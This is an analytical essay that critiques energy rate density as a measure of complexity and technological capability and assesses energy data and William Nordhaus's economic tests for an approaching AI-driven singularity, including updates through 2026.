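Growth was much slower before the Sun formed than afterward and was fastest in the last step, though it slowed twice in between. The total rise is a millionfold, too large for any plausible error to explain away, but six points with this pattern do not establish a steady acceleration.

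### How the points were chosen

The line for societies depends on very few estimates, and they do not all describe the same kind of group. The value for industrial societies 200 years ago is 2.7 kilowatts per person, which is also the world average around 2010 in Chaisson's 2011 table. The value for technologists is the United States average, about 12.5 kilowatts. The fourfold rise at the end of the line therefore comes from comparing the whole world with one of its heaviest users of energy. If Chaisson had used the world average for the last point, the line would be flat for two centuries, which is also wrong, because the world used far less energy per person in 1810 than in 2010. If he had used astronauts on the International Space Station, who he mentions use about 10⁷ erg/s/g, the last step would have been twentyfold.

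The figures for machines are better documented, and Chaisson (2011) explains where they come from in *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric*. The early figures are for engines alone, and the later ones are mostly for whole vehicles. For fighters, he converts the engines' thrust on a test stand to power at 500 watts per newton, so the values are really thrust-to-weight ratios. He also moves from stationary engines to car and aeroplane engines and then to jet fighters, and each type is built to get more power out of less weight than the one before.

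Within one type of machine, progress was much slower. The average Φm of American cars rose from 6.1 × 10⁵ in 1978 to 9.1 × 10⁵ in 2004, which implies a doubling time of about 45 years. The 2004 figure was still slightly below that of the Wright brothers' 1903 engine. The Φm of fighters roughly tripled over five generations and about sixty years. Following the best machine of each period would be reasonable, but then the list should include rockets. At lift-off in 1967, a Saturn V moon rocket had a Φm of about 1.5 × 10⁸, counting the energy of its exhaust, which is nearly twice the figure for the F-35. Including it would put the peak of the line for machines 45 years before Chaisson's chapter appeared.

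At least one value also does not match the inputs given for it. Chaisson reports 2.7 × 10⁷ for the Boeing 747-400, with engines that produce "up to 110 MW" and a mass of 180 tons. Those inputs give only 6 × 10⁶, which is less than the value for an aircraft engine of the First World War. He probably meant that each of the four engines produces 110 MW, which would give 2.4 × 10⁷.

People and machines are also measured under different conditions. The figures for societies are averages over day and night, while those for machines apply when they are running, often at full power. Chaisson's typical car reaches 10⁶ erg/s/g because he assumes that it burns a day's petrol in six hours of driving. Averaged over 24 hours, it would reach only 3 × 10⁵, less than the figure for the society that uses it. Animals can also reach much higher rates in short bursts. A cheetah accelerating after its prey and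 a murre (a seabird) in flight both reach about 10⁶, like the car. Chaisson's warning about animals, that "mixing metabolic rate states creates unfair comparisons", also applies to comparing a resting population with an engine at full power.

None of the values has an error bar. Chaisson says that they are estimates and that the trend matters more than the exact magnitudes. This is fair for the overall rise, because societies gained a factor of nearly 70 and machines a factor of several thousand, so errors of a factor of two would change little. But his second conclusion, that growth may be slowing, depends on small bends in the lines. In 2014 he lowered the value for industrial societies from 5 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁵. That correction is small on a plot covering a factor of 10,000, but it reverses the conclusion, because the line for societies gets steeper after the invention of farming with the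 old value and flatter with the new one.

### Modis on jet engines, violins and S-curves

The collection printed a reply by Theodore Modis, whose list of milestones Kurzweil had used. Modis called Φm the best attempt at rigorously quantifying complexity that he had seen, but he objected to some of its results. He wrote that nobody would accept that riding a bicycle is ten times more complex than playing the violin, or that a jet engine is 1,000 times more complex than a mammal. He exaggerated the first ratio, since Chaisson gives 2 × 10⁵ for cycling and 5 × 10⁴ for the violin, a ratio of four. The second is about right, since Chaisson's value for a 747, 2.7 × 10⁷, is some 1,350 times that for the human body. Even a ratio of four is strange, because the violin is harder to learn. The measure evidently responds to physical effort, and cycling takes more effort than playing the violin.

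Modis also noticed that the points for machines level off towards the right of the plot. He took this as evidence that they follow an S-curve, and suspected that subjective estimates obscured a similar levelling for societies. He conjectured that society was past the midpoint of its S-curve and that growth in complexity would soon slow down, as he had also expected from his milestones.

The shape of the plot does not support this, because on a logarithmic axis of years before the present, even a hyperbola whose pole lies in the future flattens towards the right-hand edge, and so does a steady exponential. The dates of the machines are better evidence. Φm doubled roughly every five years from Otto's engine in 1878 to the Liberty engine of about 1917, then every 26 years from the Liberty engine to the Boeing 707 in 1959. Growth in this series slowed, although part of the change comes from switching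 from bare engines to complete aircraft, which also carry wings and seats.

Chaisson largely accepts the point about S-curves. He thinks many systems rise quickly for a limited time and then level off, and that the long curve from galaxies to machines is probably the sum of many such S-curves. If so, Φm can keep rising for as long as new S-curves begin. He also correctly insists that slower growth in complexity is not a decline in complexity. Modis expects a slowdown because the current S-curves are ageing. Chaisson declines to guess, and Modis complained that he would have welcomed an educated guess from such an expert. The plot does not show whether or when another S-curve will start.

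### Does energy rate density measure complexity?

Other critics came from "big history", a field that tells a single story from the Big Bang to the present. According to Chaisson, some of them complained that their favourite bird, jellyfish or gadget did not lie on the curve. He answers that nature is full of variation and that each type of system has a range of values. This is a sensible reply about individual cases, but he does not allow rival measures the same exceptions. He rejects the number of genes as a measure of complexity because an apple has about 57,000 and a human about 22,300, and the length of the genome because a lungfish has forty times as much DNA as a person. Yet by his own measure, Φm, a mouse is twice as complex as a human being, and an infant's brain is several times as complex as an adult's.

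A more serious problem is that Chaisson's own figures contradict his claim that living things have higher values than stars and galaxies "without exception". His 2011 paper gives 900 erg/s/g for plants in general and for algae, but 4,000 for a star of ten solar masses that has begun to fuse oxygen shortly before it explodes. By this measure, the dying star is more complex than the average plant and as complex as a frog.

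Some big historians object to including machines. They distinguish complexity that arises naturally from complexity that people build for their own purposes. Chaisson replies that people are part of nature, so anything they make should be measured the same way as everything else. He asks why a vacuum cleaner or a lawn mower should be less complex than a person, and invites sceptics to try "cleaning a carpet with your brain". He accepts the result that jet aircraft "may well be a hundred times more complex than a thinking mammalian being".

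Chaisson is right that a measure should not make a special exception for human products. But doing something people cannot do does not make a machine more complex than they are. A hammer can drive in a nail, which a brain cannot do, without being more complex than a brain. He also supports ranking jets above mammals by citing their Φm values, which is circular because the dispute is about whether Φm measures complexity. He has deferred to the measure before. He once wrote that a galaxy was as complex as a tropical forest, but later withdrew this as a subjective impression because galaxies have such low values.

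An independent check would start with systems whose complexity people can compare another way, such as by counting parts. A half-kilogram hair dryer that uses 1,800 watts has a Φm of 3.6 × 10⁷. This is higher than Chaisson's figure for a Boeing 747, even though the hair dryer has a few dozen parts and the 747 has about six million.

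## Whether energy use can stand in for technological capability

Chaisson calculated energy rate density, Φm (the power a system uses per unit of mass), for five computers. Computers are a better test of this measure than violins or hair dryers, because engineers have always rated them by speed. If energy flow tracks technological capability, Φm should have risen roughly in step with speed.

### From ENIAC to an AI server rack

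Chaisson chose computers he had used himself, except for ENIAC, the US Army's room-sized machine of 1946. The last two columns below are additions that show each machine's approximate speed and the energy it needed per operation.

| Computer | Φm (10⁴ erg/s/g) | Operations per second | Joules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 6.4 | 5,000 | 35 |
| UNIVAC, 1951 | 9.5 | 1,900 | 66 |
| Cray-1, 1976 | 32 | 160 million | 0.0007 |
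| Desktop, 1990 | 20 | about 20 million | 0.00001 |
| MacBook, about 2010 | 28 | 19 billion | 0.000000003 |

The speeds are only roughly comparable, because the operations counted are additions for the first two machines, simple instructions for the desktop and floating-point calculations for the others. But Φm rose about fourfold from ENIAC to the MacBook, while speed rose about four-millionfold. Ranking the machines by Φm also gives a different order from ranking them by speed. UNIVAC has a higher Φm than ENIAC but added numbers more slowly, and the MacBook has a lower Φm than the Cray-1 but is over a hundred times faster.

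The reason is visible if we split Φm into two factors:

Φm = (operations per second per kilogram) × (joules per operation)

Between ENIAC and the MacBook, the first factor rose about 47 billion-fold and the second fell about 11 billion-fold. Nearly all the progress cancels out, so Φm rose only about fourfold. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that smaller transistors can run at lower voltages and currents, so a chip can hold more of them without getting hotter. For decades, designers used the savings to add more and faster transistors until the machine produced as much heat as it could get rid of, so a computer's Φm mostly reflects how well it is cooled.

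Chaisson's own figures contradict his view that the growth of Φm in his series "parallels Moore's law" and may even be the reason for it. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, puts the number of transistors on a chip at 6,000 for an early Intel processor, more than a thousand times as many for the Pentium II, and nearly a hundred times as many again for the Itanium 2. The number has risen about 100,000-fold since the 1970s, while the Φm of his computers fell from 32 to 28. He also reports that an iPhone 4 has about the same Φm as an old Cray supercomputer, although it is a hundred times faster and 20,000 times cheaper.

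AI hardware extends the series. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 AI processors introduced in 2024, has a stated power of about 120 kW and a stated weight of 1.36 tonnes:

120,000 W ÷ 1,360 kg ≈ 88 W/kg ≈ 8.8 × 10⁵ erg/s/g

This is about three times the MacBook's value, though the rack is some 150,000 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic and faster still at the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use. The rack's value is also slightly less than Chaisson's value for the Wright brothers' 1903 engine. Nvidia has announced a 600 kW rack for 2027. Even if that rack weighed no more than the 2024 model, its Φm would be lower than that of a First World War aircraft engine.

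These values also depend on which parts of a system are weighed. LePoire (2023), in *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation*, objects that Chaisson's systems have no firm boundaries, since a brain needs a body to support it and including the body changes the mass. The same is true of computers. Nvidia's H100, an earlier AI processor, draws up to 700 watts, most of it through a piece of silicon that weighs about a gram and a half. Counting only that silicon gives a Φm of several billion, thousands of times the value for the rack. The choice of boundary therefore changes Φm far more than 65 years of progress in computing has.

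### How far energy per operation can fall

Energy per operation is a much better measure of progress in computing than energy per gram. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey et al., 2011) found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.57 years since 1946. Efficiency has kept growing exponentially since 2000, but more slowly. Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years. The top machine in the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by efficiency, performed 2.5 billion operations per joule in November 2012 and 72.7 billion in November 2024, which implies a similar doubling time of about two and a half years.

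There is also a physical limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT·ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The 2024 supercomputer used 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, enough in principle to erase five billion bits. Adding two 64-bit numbers and keeping only the result erases roughly 64 bits, so the machine was still about 75 million times above Landauer's limit. At the recent pace, closing that gap would take some 65 years. (A computer that never erased anything could in theory go lower still, but nobody has built a useful one.)

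Ordinary chips will probably stop becoming more efficient much sooner, because charging their wires and switching their transistors take far more energy than Landauer's minimum. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the current type of chip could become roughly 200 times more efficient. That is fewer than eight doublings, or about twenty years at the recent pace. The estimate is uncertain, but each additional doubling would add only two or three years.

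### World energy use since 2012

In 2014 Chaisson expected Φm for society as a whole to keep rising and saw "no reason to think that it will stop anytime soon", although elsewhere in the same paper he thought society might already be levelling off. We can repeat his calculation with figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the UN, keeping the average body weight of 50 kg that he used.

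| | 2012 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World energy supply | 560 exajoules (17.7 TW) | 648 exajoules (20.5 TW) |
| Population | 7.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Power per person | about 2,480 W | about 2,520 W |
| Φm (erg/s/g) | 5.0 × 10⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁵ |

Over twelve years, total energy use rose by 16% and population by 14%, so energy use per person rose by only about 2%. That increase is too small to change Chaisson's rounded value and is smaller than the likely error in the data. Yet over the same period, AI systems went from labelling photographs to writing working computer programs.

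According to Penn State's *Global Energy Consumption*, world energy use per person rose from the 1940s, levelled off in the 1980s and 1990s, and then rose again. The personal computer and the World Wide Web spread during the plateau. Much of the later rise came from China's steel mills, cement works and coal-fired power stations, most of which used technology that richer countries already had. Over periods of a decade or two, then, world energy use per person is a poor measure of how fast technology is advancing.

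### Ian Morris's estimates since the Ice Age

Energy might still be a good guide to technological capability over millennia. Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, used it in his book *Why the West Rules—For Now*, which compares how well Eastern and Western societies could get things done. *Social Development* (Morris, 2010) explains his method. He estimates "energy capture", all the energy people obtain per head, including food, animal feed, fuel and the plant matter in their houses and clothes. For each date he uses the most developed part of each region, so the Western series moves from the Middle East through Italy and north-western Europe to the United States.

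Morris starts with the best evidence, modern statistics, and works backwards. These put the United States at 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2000. For 1900 he combines figures for fossil fuels with estimates of wood and crops to get 92,000, nearly half of it from plant matter other than food. He then turns to classical Greece and Rome, then to the hunter-gatherers of 14,000 BCE, and fills the gaps using excavated houses, animal bones, wages and traces of pollution.

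He calls his 1700 figure of 32,000 a guess that is "probably less than 10 percent wide of the mark". He argues that a figure above 35,000 would leave too little room for industrial growth in the eighteenth century, and that one below 30,000 would not explain how trade and farming had expanded since 1400. This is sensible, but it assumes that the 1400 figure of 26,000 is right. That figure matches one the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971, and Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, complains that Cook gave no sources.

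The Roman figure is even less certain. Wages in the city of Rome would have bought between 15,500 and 43,000 kilocalories of wheat a day, while estimates based on the whole economy come to less than 13,000. Morris settles on 31,000 because he thinks the economic estimates leave out most of the firewood and building timber. He also checks whether raising or lowering the final scores for East and West by 10 or 20 per cent would change his comparison between them, but this does not show that the actual errors are that small.

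Growth in energy capture looks hyperbolic over the first fourteen thousand years, though Morris describes it as nearly always exponential, "with the exponent increasing over time". The last column below is a hyperbola, 60 million divided by the number of years left until 2000 CE. His figures for 8000 and 3000 BCE are enough to determine it.

| Year | Morris's estimate (kcal per person per day) | Hyperbola |
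|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 | 3,750 |
| 8000 BCE | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 3000 BCE | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 1000 BCE | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 CE | 31,000 | 31,600 |
| 1000 CE | 26,000 | 60,000 |
| 1700 CE | 32,000 | 200,000 |
| 1900 CE | 92,000 | 600,000 |
| 2000 CE | 230,000 | infinite |

A curve fitted to Morris's figures up to Roman times matches fourteen thousand years of data and predicts infinite energy capture in 2000 CE. Energy capture then fell, and the West did not pass the Roman level again until about 1700. The close fit may partly reflect how smoothly Morris filled the gaps between the dates he knew more about. Even so, a curve that fitted closely for that long did not predict the sixteen-century interruption.

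Energy capture has grown close to exponentially since 1800, by 0.89% a year in the nineteenth century and 0.92% in the twentieth. Under a hyperbola of this kind, the growth rate should have more than doubled, as the level did. Growth may also have stopped earlier than Morris's dates suggest, because Cook put North American energy capture at 230,000 around 1970, the same as Morris's figure for 2000.

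In his book, Morris extended the twentieth-century trend of his whole index, which combines energy capture with city size, war-making capacity and information technology. If that trend continues, the Eastern and Western scores meet in 2103, after rising by about 4,000 points in a century, compared with 900 points since the Ice Age. He took this as a sign that the coming century would bring either a transformation of the kind Kurzweil describes or a collapse. The energy part of the trend has not held in the United States, the country he used for 2000. Energy use per person there has fallen by about a fifth since then, partly because gas and wind replaced coal and some heavy industry moved abroad. Over the same period, American companies built many of the world's most capable AI systems.

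### David LePoire's search for a turning point

If growth in complexity follows an S-curve, its inflection point might show up in energy and economic data. In *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity*, LePoire looks for this point in several places and concludes that a global transition is close.

LePoire starts with energy use per person, which he puts at 100 watts from food alone, 500 watts in late-Renaissance Europe, 3,500 watts in the United States in 1860 and 15,000 watts there today. Each step is a factor of roughly four to seven. He compares this with Feigenbaum's number, about 4.67, which comes from the mathematics of how some systems become chaotic. As a driving quantity increases, such a system repeatedly splits between more states. Feigenbaum's number is the factor by which the gaps between successive splits shrink, so the driving quantity approaches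 a finite value in ever smaller steps. LePoire's energy figures rise in ever larger steps, so the resemblance between the numbers is probably a coincidence.

His other indicators point to different dates:

- In 1977 the physicist Cesare Marchetti used S-curves to predict how coal, oil, gas and nuclear power would replace one another. The shares instead stayed roughly constant after 1980.
- Public concern about the environment peaked around 1915, 1972 and 1995, and LePoire places the middle of this sequence in 1972.
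- Discoveries in fundamental physics, sorted into twelve subfields, follow an S-curve with its inflexion around 1925.

The first of these is a failed S-curve forecast, which is odd evidence for a larger S-curve. The physics result is weak because physicists often need decades to recognise which discoveries were fundamental, so a list compiled at any date will seem to tail off towards the end. LePoire also expected income per head to converge between regions as technology spread, but in his data the leading countries were still pulling ahead. One indicator puts the start of a transition in 1925, another puts it in 1972, and a third does not show it yet, so a transition is difficult to date and equally difficult to rule out.

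LePoire has also proposed replacing Chaisson's measure with the total energy flowing through a society. In *A Potential Simple Analogous Heat Flow System*, he points out that a jet engine is useful only in a society with airports, factories and passengers. Measuring the whole society avoids ranking jets above mammals. In his account, energy flow has risen four- or fivefold whenever complexity rose threefold. By that rule, the 16% rise in world energy use between 2012 and 2024 corresponds to a rise in complexity of about 11%. Nobody has an independent measure of complexity to check this against, and the rule assumes that the old relationship still holds. LePoire himself doubts whether it will, and in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* he asks whether complexity could keep rising without more energy, as computing speed has done for a given amount of power.

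### Electricity for data centres

World totals might not show a rapid change in the small part of the economy that runs AI. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of world consumption. It projected growth of about 15% a year, to 945 TWh in 2030. At that rate, projected use in 2025 is roughly 475 TWh.

The share used for AI is harder for outsiders to establish, because data-centre operators rarely report it separately. The IEA projected that electricity use by accelerated servers, most of which run AI, would grow by 30% a year and account for almost half of the total increase in data-centre use by 2030. This implies that these servers used about 65 TWh in 2024 and 85 TWh in 2025, or 16% and 18% of the data-centre total, excluding their cooling. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher in Amsterdam, used chip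 production to estimate that AI accounted for up to 20% in 2024 and could approach half by the end of 2025, far more than the 18% derived from the IEA's projection.

On either estimate, AI barely affects Φm for society. By the IEA's figures, AI servers used less than one watt per person in 2024, out of about 2,500 watts per person for all purposes. AI's electricity use could double several times before the change was visible in Chaisson's plot.

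### What an electricity meter can measure

Energy data have advantages over lists of milestones. A joule was the same in 1900 as it is now, and people who disagree about the singularity can use the same measurements. Although a company can tune an AI system to do well on a benchmark, a large data centre needs a power supply that others can measure. The figures still depend on accounting rules. Morris's figure for the average American works out at 11 kilowatts, while LePoire gives 15.

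The best use of these data is to set limits on hardware. Total computing is the energy supplied to computers multiplied by operations per joule. For it to follow a hyperbola, at least one of these must keep doubling in less and less time. The doubling time of efficiency has lengthened, as we saw, and world electricity generation took about 24 years to double after 2000. AI can grow faster than the electricity supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. But if the electricity used by AI servers grew 30% a year, by about 2048 they would need as much as the whole world generated in 2024. If chips also became 200 times more efficient, the world could then run roughly 100,000 times as much AI computing as in 2024. New power stations would raise that limit, though they take years to build.

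Waste heat sets a more distant limit on energy use. Chaisson calculates that the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and that releasing another 4% of that amount as heat, or 4,800 terawatts, would warm the surface by about 3 °C even without greenhouse gases. If the use of non-renewable energy grew by 2% a year, the world would reach that level in about 280 years. At 1.2% a year, the average from 2012 to 2024, it would take about 450 years. Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid the problem, because they use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

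A limit on hardware does not limit what the hardware can do. A rack of processors draws about the same power whether it is training a model on good text or on the same text with the words scrambled, but only the first model will be useful. Electricity use does not reliably reveal improvements in software either. If an AI system rewrote its own code to do the same work with a tenth of the computing, electricity use might fall by 90%, stay the same because the operator ran ten times as many copies, or rise because cheaper AI attracted enough new customers. Any of these outcomes could occur at the start of Good's intelligence explosion, or in an ordinary year when human programmers improved the software.

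## William Nordhaus's economic tests for an approaching singularity

Economic statistics measure what people pay for, so they can reflect software improvements that don't show up in electricity use. The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, used these statistics to look for signs of a singularity. He defines a singularity as advances in computing and AI making the whole economy grow faster and faster, and sets the threshold at growth of 20% a year. He circulated a first version of his paper in 2015 and published the final version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, in 2021. In its introduction, he tentatively concluded that the singularity is not near and offered his tests as a source of "early warning signs".

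### Why an elasticity of 1 is the dividing line

Computing has become vastly cheaper since 1940 without making the economy grow much faster. Nordhaus argues that this is because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Cheap computing can therefore transform growth only if information capital, such as computers and software, can easily replace those other inputs.

Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms increase their use of capital relative to labour when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If capital becomes 10% cheaper and σ is 1.25, firms use roughly 12.5% more capital per worker, so their spending on capital rises relative to wages. If σ is 0.8, they use only about 8% more, and their relative spending on capital falls. If σ is exactly 1, the larger quantity offsets the lower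 price and relative spending stays the same. As capital keeps getting cheaper, its share of income heads towards 100% if σ is above 1 and towards zero if σ is below 1.

Nordhaus treats every input other than information capital as labour. A standard equation for output, Y, is then

Y = [α·(AK)^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where K is the amount of information capital, A is its quality, L is labour and α sets capital's starting share. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the capital term can raise output without limit, even if labour never grows. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, the capital term shrinks towards zero as capital grows, and the fixed supply of labour puts a ceiling on output. The table shows what happens if capital starts with a third of income and only AK, the effective amount of information capital, increases.

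| Elasticity (σ) | Output after AK rises 1,000-fold | Output after AK rises a millionfold | Capital's final share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 2% |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 33% |
| 1.25 | 31 times | about 7,500 times | 89% |

With σ at 0.8, output can never rise more than about fivefold, however good computers become.

The growth rate follows from

growth of Y = θ × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − θ) × growth of L

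where θ is capital's share of income. When σ is above 1, θ approaches 1 and output becomes proportional to AK. People reinvest a fixed fraction of output in new capital, so the growth rate of K becomes proportional to A, which is itself growing exponentially. In Nordhaus's example A grows by 10% a year, so the growth rate of capital eventually doubles about every seven years. He calls this unbounded growth, but output follows a double exponential, which has no pole, so a date for his singularity depends on the 20% threshold.

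In the example, labour is constant and σ is 1.25. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches 80%. The capital stock must then be growing by 15% a year, since 0.8 × (10% + 15%) = 20%. Wages also grow rapidly, because in this equation they grow 1/σ, or 80%, as fast as output. By year 80 they are rising by 200% a year, although workers receive a tiny share of income.

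The example assumes much faster progress than the American economy has achieved. With capital's share at 40%, a 10% annual improvement in all capital would by itself add 4% a year to output, about twice the actual growth in output per hour. Nordhaus notes that slower progress greatly delays the singularity.

He also considered whether consumers might accelerate growth by shifting their spending towards goods that are getting cheaper. Even if they did, total growth would only approach that of the fastest-growing industry. American data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929 show a slight shift away from such goods, which slows growth by about 0.1% a year.

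### The six tests

The published paper proposes six tests of whether capital is replacing labour in this way. Nordhaus's 2017 revision gives the following results for the United States. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain.

| Test | Data | Sign expected before a singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Non-farm business, 1948–2014, and earlier studies | Above 1 | Ambiguous |
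| Growth of total factor productivity | By decade, 1890–2014 | Rising | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | 1948–2015 | Rising | Positive: up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital stock relative to output | Private business, 1960–2012 | Rising ever faster | Negative: falling throughout |
| Information capital's share of all capital | 1960–2012 | Rising | Positive: up from 4.6% to 10.1% |
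| Unmeasured computing gains, showing up as faster productivity growth in other industries | By industry, 1987–2014 | Rising | Negative: growth slowed in 20 of 34 industries |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two tests that passed. Capital's share of income would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital's share of the capital stock would take more than a century to reach 80%. But the 80% threshold comes from his simulation of capital's share of income. That simulation contains only one kind of capital, so it doesn't show how large information capital's share of the stock must be before growth takes off.

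The elasticity matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Earlier estimates ranged from 0.7, for manufacturing, to about 1.25. Nordhaus's own estimate for 1948–2014 was 1.08 if technology had favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if it had steadily favoured one of them. Totals for the whole economy look much the same whether capital's share rises because firms easily replace workers with machines or because new inventions happen to make capital more valuable. For information capital alone, he found elasticities above 1 over 1929–2015, but only 0.6 for computers after 2000, when computers' share of firms' spending fell even as their prices dropped.

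The capital–output test does not quite follow from his model. In the calculation above, with σ at 1.25, the ratio of effective capital to output can rise to at most 243 times its starting level, so it must level off, and it does so as growth accelerates. If statisticians left out quality and measured only K, the ratio would eventually fall. A falling ratio is therefore weak evidence against a singularity, though the data also show a slowdown in information capital. The stock of software grew 18% a year faster than output in 1960–90, but only 3% a year faster in 2000–12.

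### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab began updating the tests monthly in June 2026. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps the tests on productivity, capital's share and information capital. It drops the elasticity and unmeasured productivity because they are difficult to track, and the capital–output ratio because its expected direction is unclear. It adds other measures, including interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" in July 2026, when it rated two of the twelve measures as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral.

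The strong ratings are less impressive than they sound, because a series can earn one without accelerating. For each series, the lab fits a trend from about 1997 to 2019, takes the trend's value in 2010, and checks whether the latest year's value lies outside the normal range around it. A share that has risen steadily since 1997 will eventually count as strong evidence if it keeps rising at the same pace. Both series rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue their earlier upward trends. The lab intended persistent trends to count, but Nordhaus also extrapolated a persistent trend to 2100.

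Official figures show that US productivity growth has risen since 2019, which is the sign Nordhaus was looking for, but only to about its long-run average. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour in non-farm business has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in 2007–19. The average since 1947 is 2.1%, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports. Growth has also slowed recently. The Polish newspaper report *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised growth of 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, followed by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The 3.6% in the Tribune's headline is one quarter's growth converted to an annual rate. Total output shows no sustained acceleration either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*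 finds growth above 3.5% only in 2004, during the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

Capital's share of income is the most striking figure. Workers received 53.0% of non-farm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47.0% for everyone else. If that remainder grew at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2097, almost exactly when he expected.

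Labour's share seems to have fallen faster recently, though much of the drop had little to do with machines. Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first published a share of 53.8% for the end of 2025, and a continued fall at the recent pace would bring the 80% date forward to the 2050s. Labour's share falls when prices and productivity together rise faster than hourly pay. In the second quarter of 2026, at annual rates, prices of business output rose by 7.0%, productivity by 1.4% and hourly pay by 2.7%. Labour's share therefore fell at a rate of 5.7% a year, and about three-quarters of that fall came from prices rising faster than pay.

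The longer decline also has several possible causes. The investment firm PIMCO, in *Why US Productivity Gains No Longer Reach Workers*, points to the growth of intangible capital and the digitisation of services during the pandemic. Nordhaus warned that "capital's share" includes all income other than labour compensation, such as depreciation, mineral royalties and the income of business owners. His model predicts a rising share, but connecting the rise with AI would take evidence on where the money goes.

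For information capital, the lab found only mild evidence in equipment. Computers and related machines again make up as large a share of business equipment as they did in the early 2000s, around the time of the dot-com boom. The lab does not track their prices. Futurism reported that the first version of Nordhaus's paper did include a price test, and that two of the paper's seven indicators had the right sign. Before a singularity, the prices of capital goods should fall at an increasing rate. In Nordhaus's 2017 data, the price of information equipment relative to other consumer goods fell by an average of 21% a year in 1990–2012, but he put the fall for computers at only about 10% a year in the decade before he wrote. The high-end graphics cards compared earlier barely improved in speed per dollar between 2023 and 2025, which also suggests that price declines are not accelerating, though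 this is only one kind of product.

One of the lab's new measures tracks the mechanism more directly. It is the share of spending on electronics that eventually goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, counting every supplier along the way. If that share reached 100%, machines could make more machines without any human labour. The share is flat or slightly falling, so there is no sign yet in the statistics that chip factories and their suppliers are doing without people.

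### Late data and missing goods

A change in technology may not show up in economic data until long afterwards. Fortune (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". One explanation is the productivity J-curve. Firms first spend money and working time installing a new technology and reorganising around it, which can hold down measured productivity, and the benefits appear later. Slok was not sure that AI would follow this pattern. Fortune also quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who thought the effect was already visible in information and communication companies, whose output had risen while their employment fell.

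A delay of several years matters little for a process that takes about 70 years, as in Nordhaus's example, but it could make the tests useless as a warning if machines improved within months. The J-curve also makes refutation difficult, since people would expect flat productivity whether AI will transform the economy later or never will. To make the hypothesis testable, its supporters would need to say how long the dip should last.

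A more serious problem is that the elasticity can change, as Nordhaus accepts. He points out that halving an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while removing the last pilot makes it infinite. If computers can do nine-tenths of the tasks in an industry, the people doing the remaining tenth still limit its output. Data collected at that stage may suggest an elasticity below 1, even if machines that could do the last tenth would raise it far above 1. Nordhaus's tests can reject a singularity that is already developing smoothly, but they are much less informative about one that begins when machines can perform the last essential tasks. New human tasks may also keep appearing, as economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest, so people could remain a bottleneck indefinitely.

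The national accounts also measure new goods badly. Hal Varian, then chief economist at Google, argued that statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus gives the example of the iPhone 6 camera, which cost about $20 to make but was as good as a separate camera costing $100–200. In his sixth test, he looks for such gains indirectly. If statisticians underestimate how much better an airline's computers have become, the airline will seem to produce more from the same inputs, so its measured productivity will rise. He found no such effect across industries.

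That leaves computing bought directly by consumers, which Nordhaus puts at 2.5% of national output. He calculates that underestimating its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year would lower the national figure by 0.025 points. But 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25 points, a quarter of the productivity growth he reported for 2000–14. An error that size could account for part of a measured slowdown, but it could not hide growth anywhere near 20% a year.

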